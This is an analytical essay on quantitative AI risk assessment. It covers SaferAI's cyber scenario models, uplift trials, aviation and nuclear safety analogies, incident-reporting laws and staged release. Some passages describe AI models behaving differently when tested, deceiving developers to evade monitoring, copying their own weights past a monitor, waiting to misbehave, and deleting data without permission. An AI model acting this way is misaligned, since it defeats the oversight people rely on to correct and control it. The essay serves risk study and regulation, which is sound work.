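The total rises almost sixfold, even though no single factor much more than doubles. Multiplying the best guesses only roughly approximates the full simulation, which accounts for how lopsided the ranges are. The simulation gives a most likely total of $196 million, with a 90 percent range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

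### What the nine models found

The other scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with AI that could solve both benchmarks. The estimated harm from amateur phishing increased most at the 2025 level, because AI models could already write personal emails and research targets.

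In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The main cause of the increase also varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities.

The rankings need care too. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated harm fell with 2025-level AI. Part of the explanation was that the estimators expected clumsy AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. The rest was an artefact of how they stated their uncertainty. The simulation describes quantities such as the number of attackers with a distribution whose mean is

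(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimated number of attackers without AI ranges from 0 to 50, with 10 most likely and a mean of 15. If an AI estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. Harm then appears to fall by a third, although the estimator never predicted a fall. The AI estimators often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

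Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human experts and AI. The AI estimators' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase were in some cases more than ten times as high as the AI estimates. If 18 gangs is 70 percent too low, the correct number is 60, and the total in the table rises from $599 million to $2 billion.

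The humans were not necessarily right. One of them predicted a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The AI estimators sometimes predicted less harm from an AI model that could solve harder tasks. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because all five were the same AI model and probably shared its errors.

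### How the simplifications change the answer

In a standard Bayesian network, a "leak" term allows for causes that the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not listed every route to success. In the ransomware model, an attack that steals data but doesn't encrypt the computers counts as a failure and causes no harm. Yet some gangs now skip the encryption and threaten only to publish what they stole. Counting these attacks as successes raises the probability of success from 6.4 to 8 percent, and the yearly harm without AI from $102 million to $128 million.

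A leak term can also stand for routes that nobody has thought of. If λ is the chance of succeeding by an unlisted route, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − 0.064) × (1 − λ)

With the leak λ at 5 percent, the probability of success without AI is 11 percent and the harm is $177 million. Including the leak makes AI look less important if the unlisted routes are no easier with AI, because AI then raises the probability of success by a factor of 1.65 instead of 2.2. If AI raises λ to 20 percent, the factor is 2.8. Setting the leak to zero therefore understates total harm, but it could either exaggerate or understate the part that AI adds.

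Dependence between the steps matters about as much. Suppose half of the firms have weak security and half have strong security, and the first three steps have these probabilities:

| Step | Weak firm | Strong firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Run malicious code | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

The averages are the model's own figures, and multiplying them gives 21 percent. But gangs complete all three steps at 68 percent of weak firms and 3 percent of strong ones, an average of 36 percent, which would raise the yearly harm from $102 million to $173 million. SaferAI's questions ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. An expert who fully accounted for the fact that such a firm is more likely to be weak would answer 0.65 for the second step and 0.91 for the third, instead of the model's 0.5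 and 0.7. It is hard to know whether anyone reasons this way while filling in 50 estimates.

The models also leave out how attackers and defenders respond to successful attacks. Suppose new tools double the probability that an attack succeeds. With everything else fixed, the harm doubles to $205 million. If the extra profit then doubles the number of gangs, the harm reaches $410 million. If firms respond by patching their software faster and halve the gangs' chance of getting in, the harm falls back to $205 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they omit the link between the number of attackers and their success rate, and in their cyber report they acknowledge that they hold defences constant.

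Rare, enormous losses cause a different problem. The experts may have been thinking of ordinary attacks when they estimated the average harm per attack, and their ranges reflect only uncertainty about that average. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spreads through a shared supplier and costs $1 billion. With 128 successes a year, this would happen about once every eight years and add $128 million to the yearly average, more than doubling it, but it would not appear in most years' statistics. The simulation could not produce such a loss either, because its cost distribution has a fixed maximum. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately, which would be most of the work in building a catastrophe model.

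The two benchmarks are poor proxies for some of the relevant abilities. SaferAI uses Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, as the benchmark for ransom negotiations for that reason, though Murray and colleagues say that neither benchmark is ideal for the purpose. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, yet the phishing scenario had the largest early increase. Also, once an AI model can solve every benchmark task, the risk model produces the same result for it as for a much more capable successor.

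Finally, the models assume that every attacker has full use of the AI, with no working safeguards. If safeguards kept half the gangs in the example from getting any help, the harm with AI would be about $350 million instead of $599 million.

### Asking experts for the total

In an online discussion of the models, one critic questioned whether multiplying narrow estimates was worthwhile. The critic expected better forecasts from showing cybersecurity experts a new AI model and asking how much damage it would do in a year. Experts answering that question can consider things a fixed formula mostly leaves out, such as many attackers adopting a profitable method, defenders using the same AI to fix their software, or governments intervening. The critic thought the nuclear comparison was misleading because a reactor model contributes far more to the answer than a product of four factors does.

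SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that in some older studies breaking a question down improved the estimates. People answering a broad question may be imagining different attacks without realising it. Unlike a single number, a model also shows where the risk comes from. For example, defenders who know that getting into the network is the hardest step for attackers can decide whether to make that step even harder.

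The researchers also said that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic considered this a poor argument. The critic's strongest point is that if experts agree on every input but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the inputs, and a model whose structure the organisers chose hides that disagreement.

The researchers conceded that combining the narrow estimates might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. They hope to compare the model's estimate with one the experts give directly, which seems right. If the direct estimate were $1 billion and the model's were $200 million, the organisers could ask what the experts had included that the model had not. But agreement would be weak support for either figure if the same experts supplied both the direct estimate and the narrow ones.

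Direct forecasts of AI catastrophe disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on short-term questions. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12 percent among AI experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters.

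By 2025 the institute could score the tournament's short-term questions, but the scores did not settle the disagreement. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people who did well were no more or less worried about catastrophe than those who did badly. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of catastrophe that rely on slow progress, but it is little evidence of how likely very capable AI is to cause a catastrophe.

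### Broad bands and a bowtie

SaferAI's models cover a few attacks in detail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead tried to cover as many kinds of harm as possible. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their workbook takes an assessor through a long list of an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. This includes harm from the system succeeding at a dangerous task or failing at a useful one. The assessor then traces how the harm could spread. This procedure directly addresses completeness, which SaferAI's method mostly leaves to the choice of scenarios.

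The assessor then places likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues summarise the calculation of likelihood as

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is one in 1,000. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a precise number.

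However, bands lose information. If one band covered harm from $100 million to $1 billion a year, the ransomware example would fall in it both with and without AI, hiding a sixfold increase. Yet a rise from $95 million to $105 million would move the scenario up a band. Bands are therefore better for a first search for serious risks than for deciding whether a new AI model makes a known risk worse.

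A simulation from June 2026 addresses a much harder question, with far greater reported precision. It puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range from 11.3 to 14.4 percent. It uses a bowtie diagram, with causes on the left, loss of control in the middle, consequences on the right and safeguards along the paths. The six causes include AI that improves itself, AI that deceives its developers and deliberate misuse. The model multiplies the probability of each cause by the probability that every safeguard against it fails, then adds up the results. For deception, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7 percent.

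The range is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values tend to cancel low ones. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives about 4 percent, and setting every input to the high end gives about 30 percent. Those extremes are unlikely, but there is reason to expect the inputs to move together. For instance, better techniques for giving AI the right goals are a safeguard against three of the six causes. In the simulation's own sensitivity test, moving only the probabilities of the six causes up together gives 17.9 percent, and moving them down together gives 8.2 percent. Both results are well outside the 90 percent range.

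The simulation also misstates severity. Its expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 is presented as the severity if control is lost, and as a sign that safeguards would contain most of the harm. But the formula has already multiplied severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds six consequences that could occur together. The result therefore provides no evidence that loss of control would be mild.

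The simulation's agreement with published expert estimates is offered as support for it, but its inputs came from much of the same literature. According to its notes, many values were inferred because no source gave a figure, and better calculations would not turn the inputs into evidence.

### Comparing the models with attacks and trials

The predictions of SaferAI's cyber models can be tested decades sooner than the 2070 forecast. Murray and colleagues propose testing the models by comparing them with attack statistics and by publishing forecasts of experimental results before anyone runs the experiments.

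Attack statistics could expose a large error, such as a model predicting ten times as much damage when the yearly figures hardly change, but smaller effects would be hard to detect. The AI estimators expected attempts per gang to rise by 25 percent, from 200 to 250. By comparison, the average ransom in one industry survey halved in a year, and the number of active ransomware groups rose by 40 percent in another count. Firms also seldom report failed attacks, and sources define an attempt differently. One count found 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, while the total would be 140,000 if all 700 affiliates made 200 attempts each, as in SaferAI's model.

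Even a clear rise would not show that AI had caused it, because attackers and defenders also change their methods as AI models change. Security companies that see many attacks could look for more specific changes, such as a higher success rate at one step that the risk model predicts AI will make easier.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some participants access to AI and compare them with a group that has none. Random assignment helps show whether AI caused any difference, but measuring its effect on just one step of an attack may require a large trial. The AI estimators expected AI models of 2025 to raise a gang's chance of getting into a network from 60 to 66 percent. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A change this small still matters, because if each of nine steps became 10 percent more likely to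 succeed, the whole attack would be 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

The same difficulty affects *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, about half with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

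The trial is good evidence against AI having a very large effect on novices. If AI had made them ten times as likely to finish, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. But so few people finished in either group that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

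If a scenario model contains three such tasks in a row and the same factor applies to each, the central estimate for the chain is 1.4³, or about 2.7, with a range from 0.4 to 18. A result that looks like "no effect" for one task is therefore compatible with a wide range of effects on the chain.

The trial is more informative about the overall success rate than about the uplift. If only about one novice in 17 can finish the core tasks, with or without AI, a model that assumed a 50% success rate would overstate the risk from novices by a factor of about eight. The trial did not measure how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials, or how many people an attack would harm. It also did not test trained biologists or later AI models. If AI left laboratory success unchanged but doubled the number of people who tried, the expected harm would still double.

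## Which checks work for catastrophic AI risk

Laboratory trials and attack statistics can check single steps in a scenario model, but not its estimate of how often a catastrophe will happen. Nuclear and aviation engineers had the same problem and dealt with it partly by changing designs slowly while they gained experience. AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, followed by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September, GPT-6 Astra. How much this faster pace matters depends on whether engineers in the older industries learned about risks mainly from experience or from tests and models.

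### Why airliners proved as safe as predicted

In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that knowledge about reliability in aviation came from experience. Testing cannot show that an airliner meets the one-in-a-billion-hours requirement, and a calculation can show this only if the tests behind it resemble real flight almost perfectly. For example, testers fire freshly killed birds into running engines, but specialists still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Yet airliners have turned out about as reliable as regulators predicted.

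Downer argues that regulators really depend on the record of earlier aircraft, not on the tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new aircraft will do no harm, and assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. This works because manufacturers change so little. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also study every accident for faults that testing missed. After two Comet jets were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that the rectangular windows caused cracks at their corners, which pressure tests had not revealed.

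Concorde was the exception, with a new wing shape, new alloys and twice the usual speed. The 14 aircraft in service made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one crashed in 2000. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about its safety. A single crash is limited evidence, but if Concorde had averaged one crash per million flights, the chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights would have been only 5 percent.

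He puts reactors in the same position as Concorde. About 400 were running in 2011, and they differed from one another much more than airliners do, so nuclear regulators have to rely on models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. A popular AI model, by contrast, handles more conversations in a day than Concorde made flights in its lifetime, but its developer replaces it before anyone has learned much about its rarest failures.

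Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, had already offered a rival explanation that gives more credit to work done before the first flight. If p is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it has one, then

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

If careful development and inspection justify a 99 percent probability that the software has no faults, the chance of a failure-free future never falls below 99 percent, however many flights there are. Regulators also want protection in case the software is faulty, but at first they need it only for a small fleet over perhaps six months. Those flights then provide evidence for the next six months, with a larger fleet.

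This explains why a new type of aircraft can be safe from its first day, but the paper presents it as a theory to test, and nobody had measured p. Regulators don't ask for a measurement of p either. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators require evidence that the developers followed good practice, but no statistical proof about design faults.

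Neither explanation helps AI much. Engineers can check conventional flight software against a specification, so a high p is at least conceivable. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training fits that logic to data. Nobody could reasonably claim a 99 percent chance that a large language model has no dangerous faults.

*Safe Enough?*, by the NRC historian Wellock, counters Downer's pessimism about reactors. According to a book review, it argues that nuclear safety gradually improved, largely through better quantification of risk. Downer and Wellock can both be right, because a PRA that greatly underestimates the total risk can still help engineers find a weak backup system.

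Stable designs can also create false confidence. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Downer noted in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. MCAS looked like a light modification. AI developers have no agreed way to decide whether another round of training lightly modifies a system or in effect creates a new one.

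### Shared faults, adapting attackers and recognised tests

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, so all the copies share its faults. Aircraft of one type also share design faults. Every 737 MAX had the flawed MCAS flight-control software, but a faulty sensor had to trigger it on each aircraft separately. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats an AI model's safeguards can use it on thousands of copies the same day.

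This weakens any estimate that multiplies the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work, and each copy misses a dangerous instruction 1 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it once in 10,000 cases. If half of their errors come from shared faults, the beta-factor formula gives once in 200. Using a different model as the checker helps to the extent that its faults differ. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a reply to the accident theorist Charles Perrow, argues that redundancy is not the only way to make complex systems safer. For example, an agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them, even if every copy of the model has the same bad judgement.

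Shared faults also make long failure-free records less reassuring. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes that tests are independent with one who allows for the worst dependence consistent with their beliefs. As successful tests accumulate, the first assessor becomes almost certain that the system is reliable enough. The cautious assessor's confidence grows more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. One explanation is that an extremely long run of successes may mean the tests were all alike.

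Attackers pose a different problem because, unlike earthquakes, they adapt to defences. If a safeguard blocks 99 of the 100 methods that testers try, but attackers find and share the remaining one, the safeguard may stop almost none of them. Adaptation weakens comparisons with past data, including attack statistics and precursor counts, because defenders have since learned to stop some of the recorded attacks. It also limits what an uplift trial can show about next year's attackers. Paying outsiders to attack a model before release is still a good way to find weaknesses, but their success rate does not predict the success rate of real attacks.

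Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, which makes simulator trials and deployment simulation less reliable. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only then, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas a model might learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More tests of the same kind would miss the behaviour in either case. Monitoring real use is a better check, but it finds the behaviour only after release and may fail if the model also detects the monitoring.

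### What an AI precursor programme would need

Counting near misses could still work for AI. The NRC's programme depends on a definition of a precursor, a legal duty to report, and a model to score events.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 cases, already accepts a "near harm event" as well as actual harm, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). But people submit cases by hand, mostly after the events have become public, so the database is unlikely to contain near misses inside AI companies. A nuclear-style definition of a near miss would include any event in which a safeguard against catastrophe failed, even if another safeguard prevented the harm. For example, an agent might try to copy its own weights to an outside server and get past the monitoring system, but be stopped by a limit on network traffic.

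The laws on AI incidents mostly start from harm instead.

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Departures from the licence and failed or weakened safety functions, with or without harm | Hours for the most urgent events, usually 60 days for a written report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, also serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
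| California, since January 2026 | Three kinds of incident that involve actual harm, and one kind of dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, under a law amended to bring it closer to California's | 72 hours |

In the EU, the duty comes from the AI Act, which also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and keep them secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can choose to comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which classes the theft of a model's weights as a reportable security breach. In California, such theft is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

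Among these laws, California's rule on deception comes closest to a duty to report near misses. It applies even if nobody was hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. However, the developer decides whether the risk was materially higher, so a company that calls the event minor need not report it. The nuclear rule gives owners less discretion, because they must report the failure of a safety function without first judging how close it came to causing an accident.

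The reports may also contain too little detail to score. A New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved a model in internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. NRC analysts badly underrated the 1977 event at Davis-Besse because the owner's report included too little about the crew's mistake. New York's planned oversight office could ask for more detail. The state's maximum fines are small for a company with billions in revenue. They are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

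Companies also have to notice an event before they can report it, so a low count of near misses from a company with gaps in its monitoring would not be reassuring.

Scoring is the hardest part. Suppose analysts think that the network limit in the example would fail one time in 20, and that the developer would then fail to recover or disable the copied model half the time. The event scores 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and forty such events would add up to one expected escape. But both numbers are guesses, and an agent that has already evaded the monitor may be unusually good at evading the network limit too. SaferAI's cyber models could be a better starting point because they already include a probability for each step of an attack. In its ransomware model, an attack's chance of success rises from 11 percent when it has just entered the network to 80 percent when it has reached the last step.

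Analysts could begin without scores, by listing which safeguards failed and which failed together. This would reveal shared causes and paths to failure that the risk models leave out. Analysts would also need to record how much each AI model had been used, because ten near misses in a thousand agent tasks are much more alarming than ten in a billion.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

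Nuclear plant owners report reliably partly because NRC inspectors work permanently at their plants. Anthropic and OpenAI now have a similar arrangement with embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but examine the companies' models from within.

This gives outsiders a chance to see events that a company would not choose to report. But the evaluators are there by agreement with the companies. A nuclear plant's owner cannot send the inspectors away, and the NRC can fine the owner or shut the plant down. Inspectors also check the plant against its licence and detailed rules, while AI evaluators mostly have the company's own policies to check against. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with four older industries. It describes government-set limits and mandatory inspections as the norm in those industries, and self-governance as the norm in AI.

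How much the evaluators can publish also matters. If a company keeps the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions secret, outside reviewers cannot check those conclusions, much as Lewis's group could not follow the Reactor Safety Study's calculations. A government inspector with access to the evidence could check it without making it public.

### Earning trust through staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users and adds more only as long as nothing goes wrong. The question is how much more we should trust the system after each safe stage.

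Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent causes a serious failure in one use per million. An assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the claim is wrong and the true rate is one in 1,000. By the formula for flawed arguments, the risk of the first use is then about 101 per million. If the claim is wrong, the agent has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure. If it is right, the chance is 99.9 percent. After 1,000 failure-free uses, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the claim is wrong at

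(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 4%

After 5,000 failure-free uses, it is below 0.1 percent.

This is too optimistic, because the assessor doesn't know that a wrong claim means a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance that the claim is wrong is still about 6 percent after 5,000 failure-free uses. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make this point in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). The failure rate assumed for a wrong claim has to change as safe use accumulates, because the original rate soon becomes implausible.

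Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs from an assessor and finds the highest risk consistent with those beliefs and the record. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out the mathematics for a case like this one. The table compares the results for the agent, assuming that its failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000.

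| Failure-free uses | Risk of the next use if a wrong claim means 1 in 1,000 (per million) | Highest risk consistent with the record (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

After 5,000 uses, the cautious estimate is about five times the ordinary one. In that worst case, the true rate is about one in 4,800, so 5,000 safe uses would not be surprising.

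Claiming a lower failure rate would barely reduce the initial risk. If the developer claimed one failure per billion uses and the assessor still had 10 percent doubt, the initial risk would be 100 per million instead of 101. A fallback claim would help much more. The initial risk would fall to 11 per million if the developer could show that the failure rate was at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim was wrong, perhaps because of strict limits on what the agent can do.

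Bishop and colleagues also calculated that an assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that a system has no dangerous faults can be about 94 percent sure of no mishap over five times as much use as it has already had safely. If 10,000 people use an agent for a month without a mishap, that confidence applies to the same group's next five months of use. If the developer opens the agent to a million people after the first month, it applies only to the next day and a half. An assessor who starts out only 50 percent sure can have 95 percent confidence of no mishap over only a fifth as much use as the system has already had.

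The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same. If the developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools, the old record no longer describes it. If there is good reason to think the change did no harm, an assessor can carry over some of the evidence, but not all of it. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts out 80 percent confident in a self-driving vehicle and 90 percent confident that new driving conditions are no worse for it than the old ones. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence in the vehicle is 84 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 90 percent, and further old evidence would hardly raise it.

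Even the belief that the change did no harm is doubtful for a new AI model. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes in ordinary work and still be more dangerous, because it can succeed at attacks where its predecessor would have failed. It will also attract users who want to carry out such attacks.

Staged release also doesn't work when even one failure is intolerable, because it can build trust in the agent only by risking that failure. In the example, the agent has about a 10 percent chance of failing seriously during its first 5,000 uses. That risk may be acceptable if the failure is a deleted database, but not if it is a pandemic. Stopping after the first failure limits the damage from a recurring fault but doesn't prevent the first catastrophe.

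A developer could try to get around this by stopping the release after a near miss. Bishop and colleagues allow an assessor to count potential accidents, such as a vehicle leaving its safety limits, as mishaps. This makes staged release useful for catastrophic risks that give warning. An agent that sometimes disables its monitoring will probably do so in a minor task before a disastrous one. But an attacker who gets help with a weapon may give no warning that the developer can see, and a model that waits for a better opportunity to misbehave would have a perfect record until then.

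### Whether regulators should set numerical limits

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build scenario risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Public limits would let society, rather than each company, decide how much risk to accept. They don't want to rely on probabilities alone, and every industry they studied also has firm requirements that apply regardless of the calculated risk. They also want more research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove, because today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees.

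Numerical limits on nuclear risk are less rigid than they can appear. Behrens and Özcan describe a US requirement to keep core damage below 100 events per million reactor-years, and a French limit ten times stricter. But the US figure works mainly as a guideline alongside the deterministic rules. British regulators rely less on numbers and require owners to reduce risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. That approach needs an estimate of how much each measure reduces risk, which is easier to defend than an estimate of the total risk.

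The EU has not set a numerical limit on AI risk. Companies that sign the Code must model how serious harm could come about, using scenarios and up-to-date methods, and estimate its probability and severity. They may express these estimates as numbers, broad bands or words, and they set their own level of acceptable risk. This flexibility lets them be honest about how little they know, but it also makes it hard for a regulator to say that a company has accepted too much risk, or to compare two companies.

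Critics think numbers would make matters worse. Shendruk calls the extinction probabilities that AI leaders quote "a hunch with a percent sign", and argues that averaging many baseless guesses gives one baseless guess. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters of AI extinction have no special evidence or models behind their figures. This objection is strong against a single number given without reasoning, but weaker against a scenario model, because a reader can see that SaferAI chose 200 attempts per gang and try 350 instead. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, the most important inputs are also guesses, and a regulator who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it rests on them.

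Downer argues that the false authority of risk estimates left officials largely unprepared for meltdowns, which they treated as too improbable to matter. US evacuation plans dealt with small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the NRC's fallout models reached only 50 miles. Companies also built reactors side by side, where an accident at one could spread to the next. An AI developer whose risk estimate falls below a numerical limit could similarly neglect to plan for the estimate being wrong.

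A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it has written down a figure. Bishop and colleagues (2024) argue that the public debate would benefit from stating openly how likely a safety claim is to be wrong. A regulator could require companies to report that probability alongside their risk estimate, and to have emergency plans and independent safeguards whatever the estimate.

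A hard limit makes the most sense for failures that are common enough to count, such as agents deleting data without permission, because real use will soon show whether the developer's forecast was right. For catastrophes, a limit would need a margin for risks left out of the models. Benjamin and colleagues could base such a margin on the early losses of 19 launch systems. AI has no comparable record, and developers can begin to build one only if they publish their estimates before each release.
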